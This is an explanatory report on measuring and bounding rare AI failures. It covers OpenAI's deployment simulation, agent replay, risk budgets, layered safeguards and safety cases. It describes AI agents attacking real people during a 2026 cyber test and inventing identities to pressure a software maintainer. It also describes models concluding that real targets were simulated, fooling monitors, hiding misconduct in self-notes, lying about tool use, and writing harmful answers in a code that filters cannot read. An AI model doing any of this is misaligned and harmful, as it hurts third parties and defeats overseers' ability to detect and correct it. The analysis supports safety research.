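1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit over the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
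4. Fix the instructions for the graders, count how often each known misbehaviour occurs, and freeze those rates as the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

The simulated conversations have the same mix of queries that users sent recently, and they don't look like tests. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of them as evaluations, almost the same share as for real conversations.

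The study tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. Eleven categories concerned what the model writes for or to users, such as hateful text or help with violence, and nine concerned misaligned conduct, such as inventing facts or lying about what a tool returned. Identifying details were removed first, and the sample excluded business customers, outside software, temporary chats, conversations with attachments and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. People who plan to misuse a model may well be over-represented among those excluded.

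OpenAI's existing test, Challenging Prompts, reuses real prompts that made earlier models misbehave and covers nine of the categories. Over three releases, the real rate in one of these categories rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts in 7. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were for extremist content, where every model scored zero and the test therefore predicted no direction. The real rates in those three cases changed by factors of between 2.5 and 18. Over all 27 cases, including the smaller changes, the simulation was right 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16.

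The forecast rates also correlated strongly with the observed ones, at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 category-release pairs. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because some categories are a hundred times as common as others and any forecast that gets this rough ordering right will correlate well. For GPT-5.4, the one release with forecasts fixed before anyone had seen the outcomes, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for reusing the previous model's rates.

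Some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies, show how mixed the results were.

| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Inventing facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

### Where the forecasts failed

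Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat the assumption that nothing changes. The data did not support this hypothesis. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66).

That score measures how surprising the observed counts would be if the forecast were right, and common behaviours dominate it. The simulation's poor forecast for invented facts worsened its score about 70 times as much as its better forecast for extremism improved it, even though extremism had grown fivefold. The test therefore gives little evidence about how well the simulation forecasts rare failures.

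The simulation's predictions were closer than the no-change assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the other 9. However, the no-change assumption is bound to do badly on categories selected because their rates changed, and a developer can't make that selection before release. The simulation seems able to warn of large shifts, but it adds noise to the forecasts for the other categories.

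Its worst miss was calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. A developer relying on the forecast would have expected a large drop from the previous model's rate of 11.0, when in fact the behaviour became more common.

To find the cause of such errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Any gap between the new replies and the originals must come from the replay software, because the model and the conversations are the same. They then compared replays of the old model's conversations with replays of the new model's to isolate the effect of changing users. The replay software caused most of the largest errors. With perfect replay software, the largest remaining error would have been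 a factor of about 2.5.

These results offer limited reassurance about distribution shift. The releases were months apart, the users were mostly the same people doing the same things, and each category pooled many kinds of query. Pooling makes a category's failure rate steadier by averaging over those kinds, but a rare failure that depends on a single kind of query doesn't get that benefit. Williams and colleagues also say the results are not evidence that forecasts would remain accurate after a sudden jump in what a model can do.

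OpenAI registered a first set of forecasts on March 6, 2026, ahead of GPT-5.4's release. The team then improved the replay software and filed new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The results above use the later set, so those forecasts were made without knowledge of the outcomes, but not before the release. Neither set beat the no-change assumption by a statistically convincing margin.

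### Too rare to replay

For failures that must never happen, the main limit is sample size. After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers searched about 700,000 real conversations for new kinds of misaligned behaviour. They assumed their audit would notice any behaviour that occurred at least ten times, and they wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of up to ten new kinds, or 0.5% for each. The chance of seeing fewer than ten cases is that low only if a behaviour occurs at least 20 times on average in a sample of that size. The detection threshold was therefore 20 in 700,000, or about 0.00286%.

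The audit found nothing new. But a behaviour just below the threshold could still occur almost 29,000 times in a billion replies, and in June 2025 ChatGPT's users sent a billion messages about every nine hours. The threshold also holds only if the audit catches every behaviour that occurs ten times. The only evidence for this is that the audit would have caught one behaviour, calculator hacking, before GPT-5.1's release. That behaviour was common, so catching it was a fairly easy test.

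According to OpenAI's own account of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Deployment Simulation can't be expected to measure even known behaviours if they are rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations. OpenAI therefore keeps its stress tests, its red-teaming (in which people attack a model on purpose) and its targeted work on rare, severe risks, and uses Deployment Simulation to supplement them.

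Williams and colleagues suggest a form of importance sampling for these rarer failures. They add that the method would still fail if a new model's abilities created risks that old conversations don't bring out. Old conversations can miss such risks because users weren't asking earlier models to do things those models couldn't do.

Outsiders also lack access to private conversations. When the researchers replayed 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection instead, the average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. When checking for misaligned conduct, their graders also read the model's private reasoning, so they will miss more if future models reason less openly.

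### Replaying agents

An agent's next step depends on files, websites and other programs, which may have changed since the original run. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Instead, a second model can simulate the tools by generating plausible responses.

Williams and colleagues tried this with about 120,000 runs of coding agents inside OpenAI. To test realism, they showed a judge model a real run and a simulated one and asked which was real. With a bare simulator, the judge picked the simulated run as real 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the simulator could consult the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network connections. The result is promising for code, but it doesn't show that a simulator can imitate the people an agent might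 email or a stranger's server.

### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge in which agents had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to press the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

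The report gives the number of runs, so we can calculate a rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of the ten runs came from Mythos 5, which made 43 attempts. Nine out of 43 is 21%, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 36%. The true uncertainty is larger because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions in public, and later agents found and used them.

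The other models had far fewer runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol acted out of bounds in one of 35 runs. The remaining five models had no such actions in 44 runs, about nine runs each. Nine clean runs are compatible with a true rate of up to 28%, higher than the rate measured for Mythos 5, so there are too few runs to conclude that any one of the five is safer than Mythos 5.

The 21% rate also applies only to runs of this challenge under these conditions. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. The rate doesn't show how often Mythos 5 would do something similar during ordinary office work, and AISI writes that it cannot yet say how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

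#### A freak event or a repeatable one

Replaying an incident shows how likely a failure is from a given point in a run, not how often it would occur in real use. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Anthropic restarted the test run many times from one point in the record. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. So, from that point on, Mythos 5 usually attacked.

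The overall rate is a product of two factors:

P(attack in a run) = P(run reaches such a point) × P(attack from that point)

The rate of attacks in real use depends on how often runs reach a dangerous situation and how often the system attacks once it is there. The replays measure only the second. If one run in a million reached a comparable situation, an 83% chance of attack there would still mean less than one attack per million runs on average. A run chosen for study because it ended in an attack had probably reached an unusually dangerous point.

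AISI also replayed the scenario to find out what would stop the model. The researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of its work so far, edited to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The attack rate did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) treats the behaviour as a failure of both alignment and security. The technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), adds that the model often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it would say that attacking would harm real people. In its reasoning, it frequently concluded on invalid grounds that the targets were simulated.

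A model that writes "this is only a simulation" before doing harm might be harmless outside tests, or it might mistake the real world for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment in both cases. Newer Claude models behaved better in the replays, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the reason is better training or greater awareness of being tested.

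Replaying a run can also show that a good outcome was lucky. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four earlier incidents in which its models had broken into real systems because a contractor's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. In one incident, an internal research model stopped after identifying its target as real, but it carried on attacking in most of Anthropic's replays of that run. The original run alone therefore made the model look far more careful than it was.

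#### Seven runs out of how many?

The four incidents involved seven runs. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in which a model might have reached the internet, and found three of the incidents and six of the runs. The fourth incident was in a set of records that this scan missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records of many kinds, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first filter flagged, and found nothing else as severe.

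| Runs with an incident | Records searched | Implied rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 141,000 | 1 in 23,500 |
| 7 | 481 million | 1 in 69 million |

The rates differ by a factor of almost 3,000, though they describe nearly the same events. In most of the 481 million records, the model probably had no chance to attack anything, so the lower rate mainly reflects how many irrelevant records the search included. The higher rate is closer to a useful one, but it treats every test with possible internet access as an equal opportunity for an attack, and it covers only cybersecurity tests without the usual safeguards. Neither rate measures how often these events happen when customers use the model.

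The number of failures found also depends on how the search is done. Anthropic found that monitors reading the models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. If a model's mistake can mislead the monitor, the worst failures may be the most likely to go uncounted.

OpenAI published six further incidents in September 2026 and warned that they should not be taken to reflect how often misalignment occurs, as ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports. The number of published incidents is roughly

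n × p × d

where n is the number of runs, p the chance of an incident in each, and d the share of incidents that someone finds and publishes. If a company reports twice as many incidents as the year before, its models may have become worse, or it may have run them twice as often, or searched harder. A company that reports none may simply not be looking. Without n and some idea of d, nobody can rank companies by their incident counts or forecast next year's.

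One of OpenAI's six reports includes a rate. Some models wrote notes to themselves, in the summaries they use to continue long tasks, to hide mistakes or misconduct. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, a Romanian news report, OpenAI detected this in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored while training GPT-5.6 Sol and in 0.27% for GPT-6 Astra. Because both figures cover the same kind of trial, the eightfold fall suggests that the behavior became less common, unless the newer model just became better at hiding it from the monitor. Both rates come from training, however, and OpenAI would need a count from real use to say how often customers' agents do the same.

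## From a failure rate to a bound on harm

A developer with an estimated failure rate still has to decide whether it is low enough. Safety engineers usually first choose the probability of catastrophe that they will tolerate over the system's whole life, then derive a requirement for each trial from it.

### Dividing a risk budget

The division relies on the *union bound*, which limits the chance that any of k different failures happens:

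P(at least one failure) ≤ P(failure 1) + P(failure 2) + … + P(failure k)

Like np, the sum of the probabilities of each kind of failure is an upper limit however strongly the failures depend on one another. It can overestimate the risk, because if eight kinds of failure always happened together, the chance of any failure would be only an eighth of the sum.

Suppose a chatbot has ChatGPT's June 2025 traffic, and its developer will accept at most a 1% chance of any catastrophic failure in three years, or 2.88 trillion messages. The developer lists eight kinds of catastrophe, allots 0.1% to each, and keeps the remaining 0.2% for kinds that nobody has thought of. One of the eight is helping someone to build a biological weapon. If one message in a million asks for such help, the system will face 2.88 million attempts, and the highest acceptable failure probability per attempt is

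0.001 / 2,880,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about one in 2.9 billion. By the rule of three, the developer would need about 8.6 billion clean test attempts to show this by testing alone, 3,000 times as many as the system will face in service. The shares need not be equal. A failure that is hard to prevent can have a larger share if the others get less.

The developer has to divide its allowed chance of error in the same way. If it calculates a 95% upper confidence bound for each of the eight kinds, the chance that at least one bound is too low could be as high as 40%. To be 95% confident in all eight, it needs about 99.4% confidence in each, which raises each bound from 3/n to 5.1/n.

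### The target in aviation

The best-known target of this type is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration on certifying large aircraft, recounts where the figure came from. In the 1960s, British regulators who were certifying Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that systems should cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft proved impractical, so they assumed that there were at most 100 possible catastrophic system failures and gave each an equal share:

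10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The target for each failure is therefore a share of a total risk budget, and it depends on the guess that an aircraft has 100 such failures. An aircraft with 1,000, each exactly on target, would have ten times the total risk allowed.

Engineers check this without flying an aircraft for a billion hours. They measure the failure rates of individual parts, which fail often enough to observe, and analyse which combinations of failures would bring the aircraft down. If two independent parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

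The FAA does not accept such a calculation alone. It also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, and it treats multiple failures as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Meeting the numerical limit is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. For systems too complex to test exhaustively, the FAA accepts evidence of a rigorous development process instead. It also considers crew errors infeasible to quantify.

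AI developers cannot copy this method directly, because a language model has no separate parts whose failure rates they could measure and combine. But they can measure how often the safeguards around the model fail.

### Layers of protection

If a model produces a harmful reply with probability f, and three safeguards miss such a reply with probabilities m₁, m₂ and m₃, the chance that harm gets through is

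f × m₁ × m₂ × m₃

As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out, this product is valid only if the layers fail independently.

In the weapon example, suppose the model gives a harmful answer to one attempt in 10,000. A filter on replies misses 1% of these answers, a second filter that reads the whole conversation misses 1%, and staff who watch for suspicious accounts fail to act in time in 3% of cases. The product is 3 in 10 billion, just inside the budget. Each factor is large enough to measure with a practical number of tests.

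Now suppose that one harmful answer in 1,000 is in a code that neither the filters nor the staff can read.

| Assumption about the layers | Harmful answers that pass all three | Harm per attempt | Expected cases in 2.88 million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| They fail independently | 3 in a million | 3 in 10 billion | 0.0009 |
| One answer in 1,000 defeats them all | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.29 |
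| Nothing known about dependence, worst case | 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | 2.9 |

The code raises the risk more than 300-fold and brings the chance of at least one case to 25%, against a budget of 0.1%. Testing each layer separately would barely reveal the problem, because each filter's miss rate would rise only from 1% to 1.1%.

The last row uses a bound that holds even if the layers don't fail independently. An answer that gets past every layer must get past the best one, so the share that passes all of them can't exceed the smallest miss rate. This bound gives no credit for the second filter or the staff, much as the FAA's rule gives none for backups whose independence is unproven.

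A developer can do better by testing the layers together. The product is exact if m₂ is the second layer's miss rate on the answers that the first layer missed, and m₃ is the third layer's miss rate on those that both missed. The easiest way to measure the product is to send harmful answers through the whole stack. To stay within budget, the stack can let through at most about 3.5 in a million. By the rule of three, showing this takes roughly 860,000 harmful answers with no misses. Testing the whole system would take 8.6 billion attempts, or ten thousand times as many. The stack test needs fewer because the developer can generate harmful answers on purpose, for example with a copy of the model that has had no safety training. But the copy might never write in the code, and then the test would miss the problem.

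Some safeguards that appear to have two layers work as one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a page that includes earlier plans, lists four layers planned as of October 2024: access controls, real-time filters, slower monitoring, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. In one possible version of the monitoring, a small model scans everything and passes suspicious cases to a larger one. This saves money and reduces false alarms, but it can't lower the miss rate because the larger model never receives the cases the small one misses.

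A safeguard can also break without anyone noticing. For hidden failures in aircraft, the FAA accepts a design if the failure rate times the time the failure can stay hidden is at most 1/1000. By that standard, if a filter has a one in 10,000 chance of silently breaking on any day, someone must check it at least every ten days.

The miss rates of independent layers multiply, so adding one that misses 1% of attempts offsets a hundredfold increase in attempts. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) concludes from simplified models that slightly more or better defences may withstand exponential growth in the number of independent attackers. In the example above, though, a tenth layer that couldn't read the code would add nothing, and attackers look for such gaps. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends multiple layers but says they are unlikely to be enough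 on their own, because they focus on preventing accidents.

Safety researchers often picture the layers as slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only if the holes line up. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) uses this picture to ask whether different techniques for making AI safe fail under the same conditions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) raises the same worry about software that AI models write, defend and test, since a flaw that all the models miss would pass through every stage. It also cites evidence that more capable models make more similar errors. A filter built from the same family of models as the chatbot it guards is therefore a poor candidate for an independent layer. Denying an agent permission to delete backups is a better one, because that restriction doesn't depend on any model's judgement.

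### What AI developers commit to

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends that AI developers state their risk tolerance as a probability and a severity per unit of time, such as less than an X% chance of $Y million in damage a year. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares company policies with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which similarly asks signatories for "clear and measurable thresholds" for each systemic risk.

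The companies had not done this by the end of 2025. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve developers' published safety policies on 65 criteria drawn largely from older high-risk industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. No company expressed its tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI and xAI gave figures for the harm they wanted to prevent but not for the probability they would accept. No company scored above 10% for looking for unknown kinds of risk, which the 0.2% reserve in the example is meant to cover.

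| Source | Harm in question | Probability accepted |
|---|---|---|
| FAA | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion per flight hour, for each kind of failure |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | No figure |
| xAI, December 2025 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | No figure for the harm itself |
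| Anthropic, July 2026 | Harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems | No figure |

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't deploy a highly capable model until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". The xAI row uses the definition in California's frontier AI law, which covers "foreseeable and material" risks but doesn't quantify "material".

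xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) did contain two numerical conditions for deploying a model. The model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and lie in fewer than half the cases on a test of honesty under pressure. These are scores on tests, not probabilities of harm. If one in 20 of the 2.88 million attempts in the weapon example succeeded, there would be 144,000 answers in three years. Most restricted questions are probably far less dangerous than a request for a whole weapon, and an answer is not an attack, but the gap between this condition and the budget is a factor of more than 100 million. The risk sections of xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), the version from June, no longer include these figures. They promise estimates of probability and severity and a margin of safety, without stating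 any values.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that every leading developer make a "strong argument" that its systems won't cause particular catastrophes. An earlier version committed Anthropic to reducing the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. The company now says it can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations on its own, because if careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

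Anthropic describes its regular Risk Reports as quantifying risk, but gives its overall ratings in words. It rated the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". In August 2026 it raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). An outsider can't tell whether that step was a factor of two or a hundred, or whether "low" means one in 100 or one in 10,000. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its February claim that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low.

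Companies can reasonably object that an invented number would give false precision. The FAA's number is a guide to judgement, not a sufficient test. But a stated tolerance would let outsiders see when a company relaxes it, as Stelling and colleagues argue, and would force the company to show how its safeguards combine to meet it.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks risk into scenarios and estimates how often someone starts each one, the probability that it runs to the end, and the harm that follows. With invented figures, 1,000 attempted attacks a year, a one in 10,000 chance of success and $1 billion in damage per success give an expected loss of $100 million a year. The method's developers applied it to cyberattacks that use AI. They suggest comparing the models with observed harm, for instance by reviewing a model that predicts ten times the usual damage if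 yearly harm estimates show no increase. That check works for common harms, but the attacks in this example would succeed only about once in ten years, so most years would show no damage even if the model were right.

#### Safety cases and doubt about the argument

A *safety case* is "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced the idea in 1965, and engineers maintain the document from early development until they retire the system. A safety case can combine test records, design analysis and limits on use, so it suits failures too rare to assess by testing alone.

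The argument itself may be wrong, however, and the union bound shows how much that matters:

P(catastrophe) ≤ P(catastrophe if the argument is sound) + P(the argument is unsound)

Suppose a developer's argument puts the chance of catastrophe at one in 10 million, but the developer sees a 1% chance that the argument contains a serious mistake. The upper bound on the risk is then about 1%, and lowering the one in 10 million figure barely changes it. If the argument needs 20 premises and each has a one in 1,000 chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 2%. The real risk may be much lower, since a mistaken argument doesn't make a system dangerous, but showing that requires a separate estimate of the risk if the argument is wrong.

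Barrett, Fox and Krook (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to quantify such doubts about an argument that a model cannot help with cyberattacks. They found this difficult, though the attempt can improve the safety case.

### When the largest loss dominates

Expected harm is the number of failures multiplied by the average loss per failure, and for some kinds of loss the average is a poor guide. Suppose that losses follow a power law, as in the Fréchet family of extreme value theory, so that the share of incidents with a loss above x is

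(x₀/x)^α

where x₀ is the smallest loss and α is the tail exponent. If α is above 1, the mean loss is αx₀/(α − 1). If α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite.

| Tail exponent α | Mean loss, as a multiple of the smallest | Share of all losses from the worst 1 in 1,000 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1% |
| 2 | 2 | 3% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 10% |
| 1.1 | 11 | 53% |
| 1 or less | infinite | practically all |

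This is why past incidents can understate the risk. With an exponent of 1.1, half of the mean comes from losses more than 1,000 times the smallest, but only one incident in 2,000 is that large. A record of 100 incidents has a 95% chance of including no loss that large. In records without one, the average loss is about 5.5 times the smallest, half the true mean of 11.

Real losses have an upper limit, and if the exponent is below 1, that limit largely determines the mean. With an exponent of 0.5 and a limit of a million times the smallest loss, the mean is about 2,000 times the smallest loss. Raising the limit tenfold more than triples the mean, though a record of a hundred incidents would probably look the same under either limit.

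Nobody has enough records of severe AI incidents to measure an exponent, or even to show that AI losses follow a power law. A developer who doesn't trust the average can instead bound the probability that a loss exceeds a chosen size, as the risk budget does. A tolerated probability means little without that size. If the exponent is 1, a loss above $1 billion, California's threshold, is 200 times as likely as a loss above $200 billion, which is closer to OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

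### How repair changes the sum

The budget so far assumes that the failure probability stays the same. Developers also fix what goes wrong, and engineers call the resulting improvement *reliability growth*. Suppose a system starts with 20 hidden flaws. Five of them each cause a failure once in 1,000 trials, five once in 100,000, five once in 10 million and five once in a billion. The developer notices every failure and at once repairs the flaw behind it perfectly. A flaw with probability p is still present after t trials with probability e^(−pt), so the expected failure rate on the next trial is

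Σ pᵢ e^(−pᵢt)

| Trials so far | Failure rate on the next trial, with repair | Failures so far, with repair | Failures so far, without repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 200 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 530 | 3 | 5 |
| 1 million | 1 in 2.2 million | 10 | 5,050 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 540 million | 18 | 5 million |

Each term of the sum, p × e^(−pt), is largest when p = 1/t, where it equals about 0.37/t. The expected failure rate from N flaws is therefore at most 0.37N/t. To use this bound, the developer needs an upper limit on the number of flaws but doesn't need to know how often each one causes a failure. In this example there can be at most 20 failures, so they must eventually stop, as the first Borel–Cantelli lemma implies.

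However, each flaw still causes one failure before anyone repairs it, and one is too many if the failure is catastrophic. Repair protects against catastrophe only if the same flaw first causes milder failures. If a flaw causes K mild failures for every catastrophic one, and the developer notices a share d of the mild ones, the chance that the catastrophe comes before the first noticed warning is

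1/(1 + Kd)

With 1,000 mild failures per catastrophe, that chance is 0.1% if the developer notices every one, and 9% if it notices 1% of them.

The time a repair takes can matter even more. Suppose a flaw in a service with ChatGPT's June 2025 traffic causes a mild failure once in a billion messages and a catastrophic one once in a trillion. The first mild failure occurs after about nine hours on average, with a 0.1% chance that a catastrophic one occurs first. If the repair then takes a week, users send another 18 billion messages, and the chance of a catastrophic failure during that week is 1.8%. Switching off the affected feature as soon as the first mild failure is detected would avoid most of the risk.

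Some catastrophic failures may not be preceded by milder ones. Stelling and colleagues note that older industries improved safety by learning from accidents, but that irreversible or global harms from AI could remove that opportunity. A developer can look for milder versions of such a failure in simulations, but has to guess which mild failures share a cause with the catastrophic one.

Repairs can also introduce flaws. If each repair has a 20% chance of adding one, 20 original flaws lead to 25 failures in the long run. If every repair added one, the failures would never stop. Retraining is a risky repair because it changes weights that the model uses for every query, whereas replacing a valve leaves the rest of an aircraft unchanged. Even for aircraft, the FAA expects a manufacturer to assess how any modification affects the existing safety analysis.

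Replacing the whole model can lead to many more failures than repairing it. Suppose the developer in the example replaces the system after every million trials with one that has 20 new flaws of the same kinds. Over a billion trials there would be about 10,500 failures, compared with 18 for a single system that the developer kept and repaired. This is a pessimistic case, because developers carry over tests, filters and training examples from one model to the next. But even if each replacement had only a tenth as many new flaws, there would be more than 1,000 failures.

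Scheduled risk reviews can take account of a new model's design and test results, but they can't give it a record in service. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with separate analyses of significantly more capable models, and xAI plans a full assessment at least once a year, with smaller evaluations when it updates a model. A developer can build that record by first sending the new model a small share of traffic. One percent of ChatGPT's June 2025 traffic for a week would be 184 million messages, enough for a 95% chance of seeing a given kind of failure at least once if it occurs once in 60 million messages.
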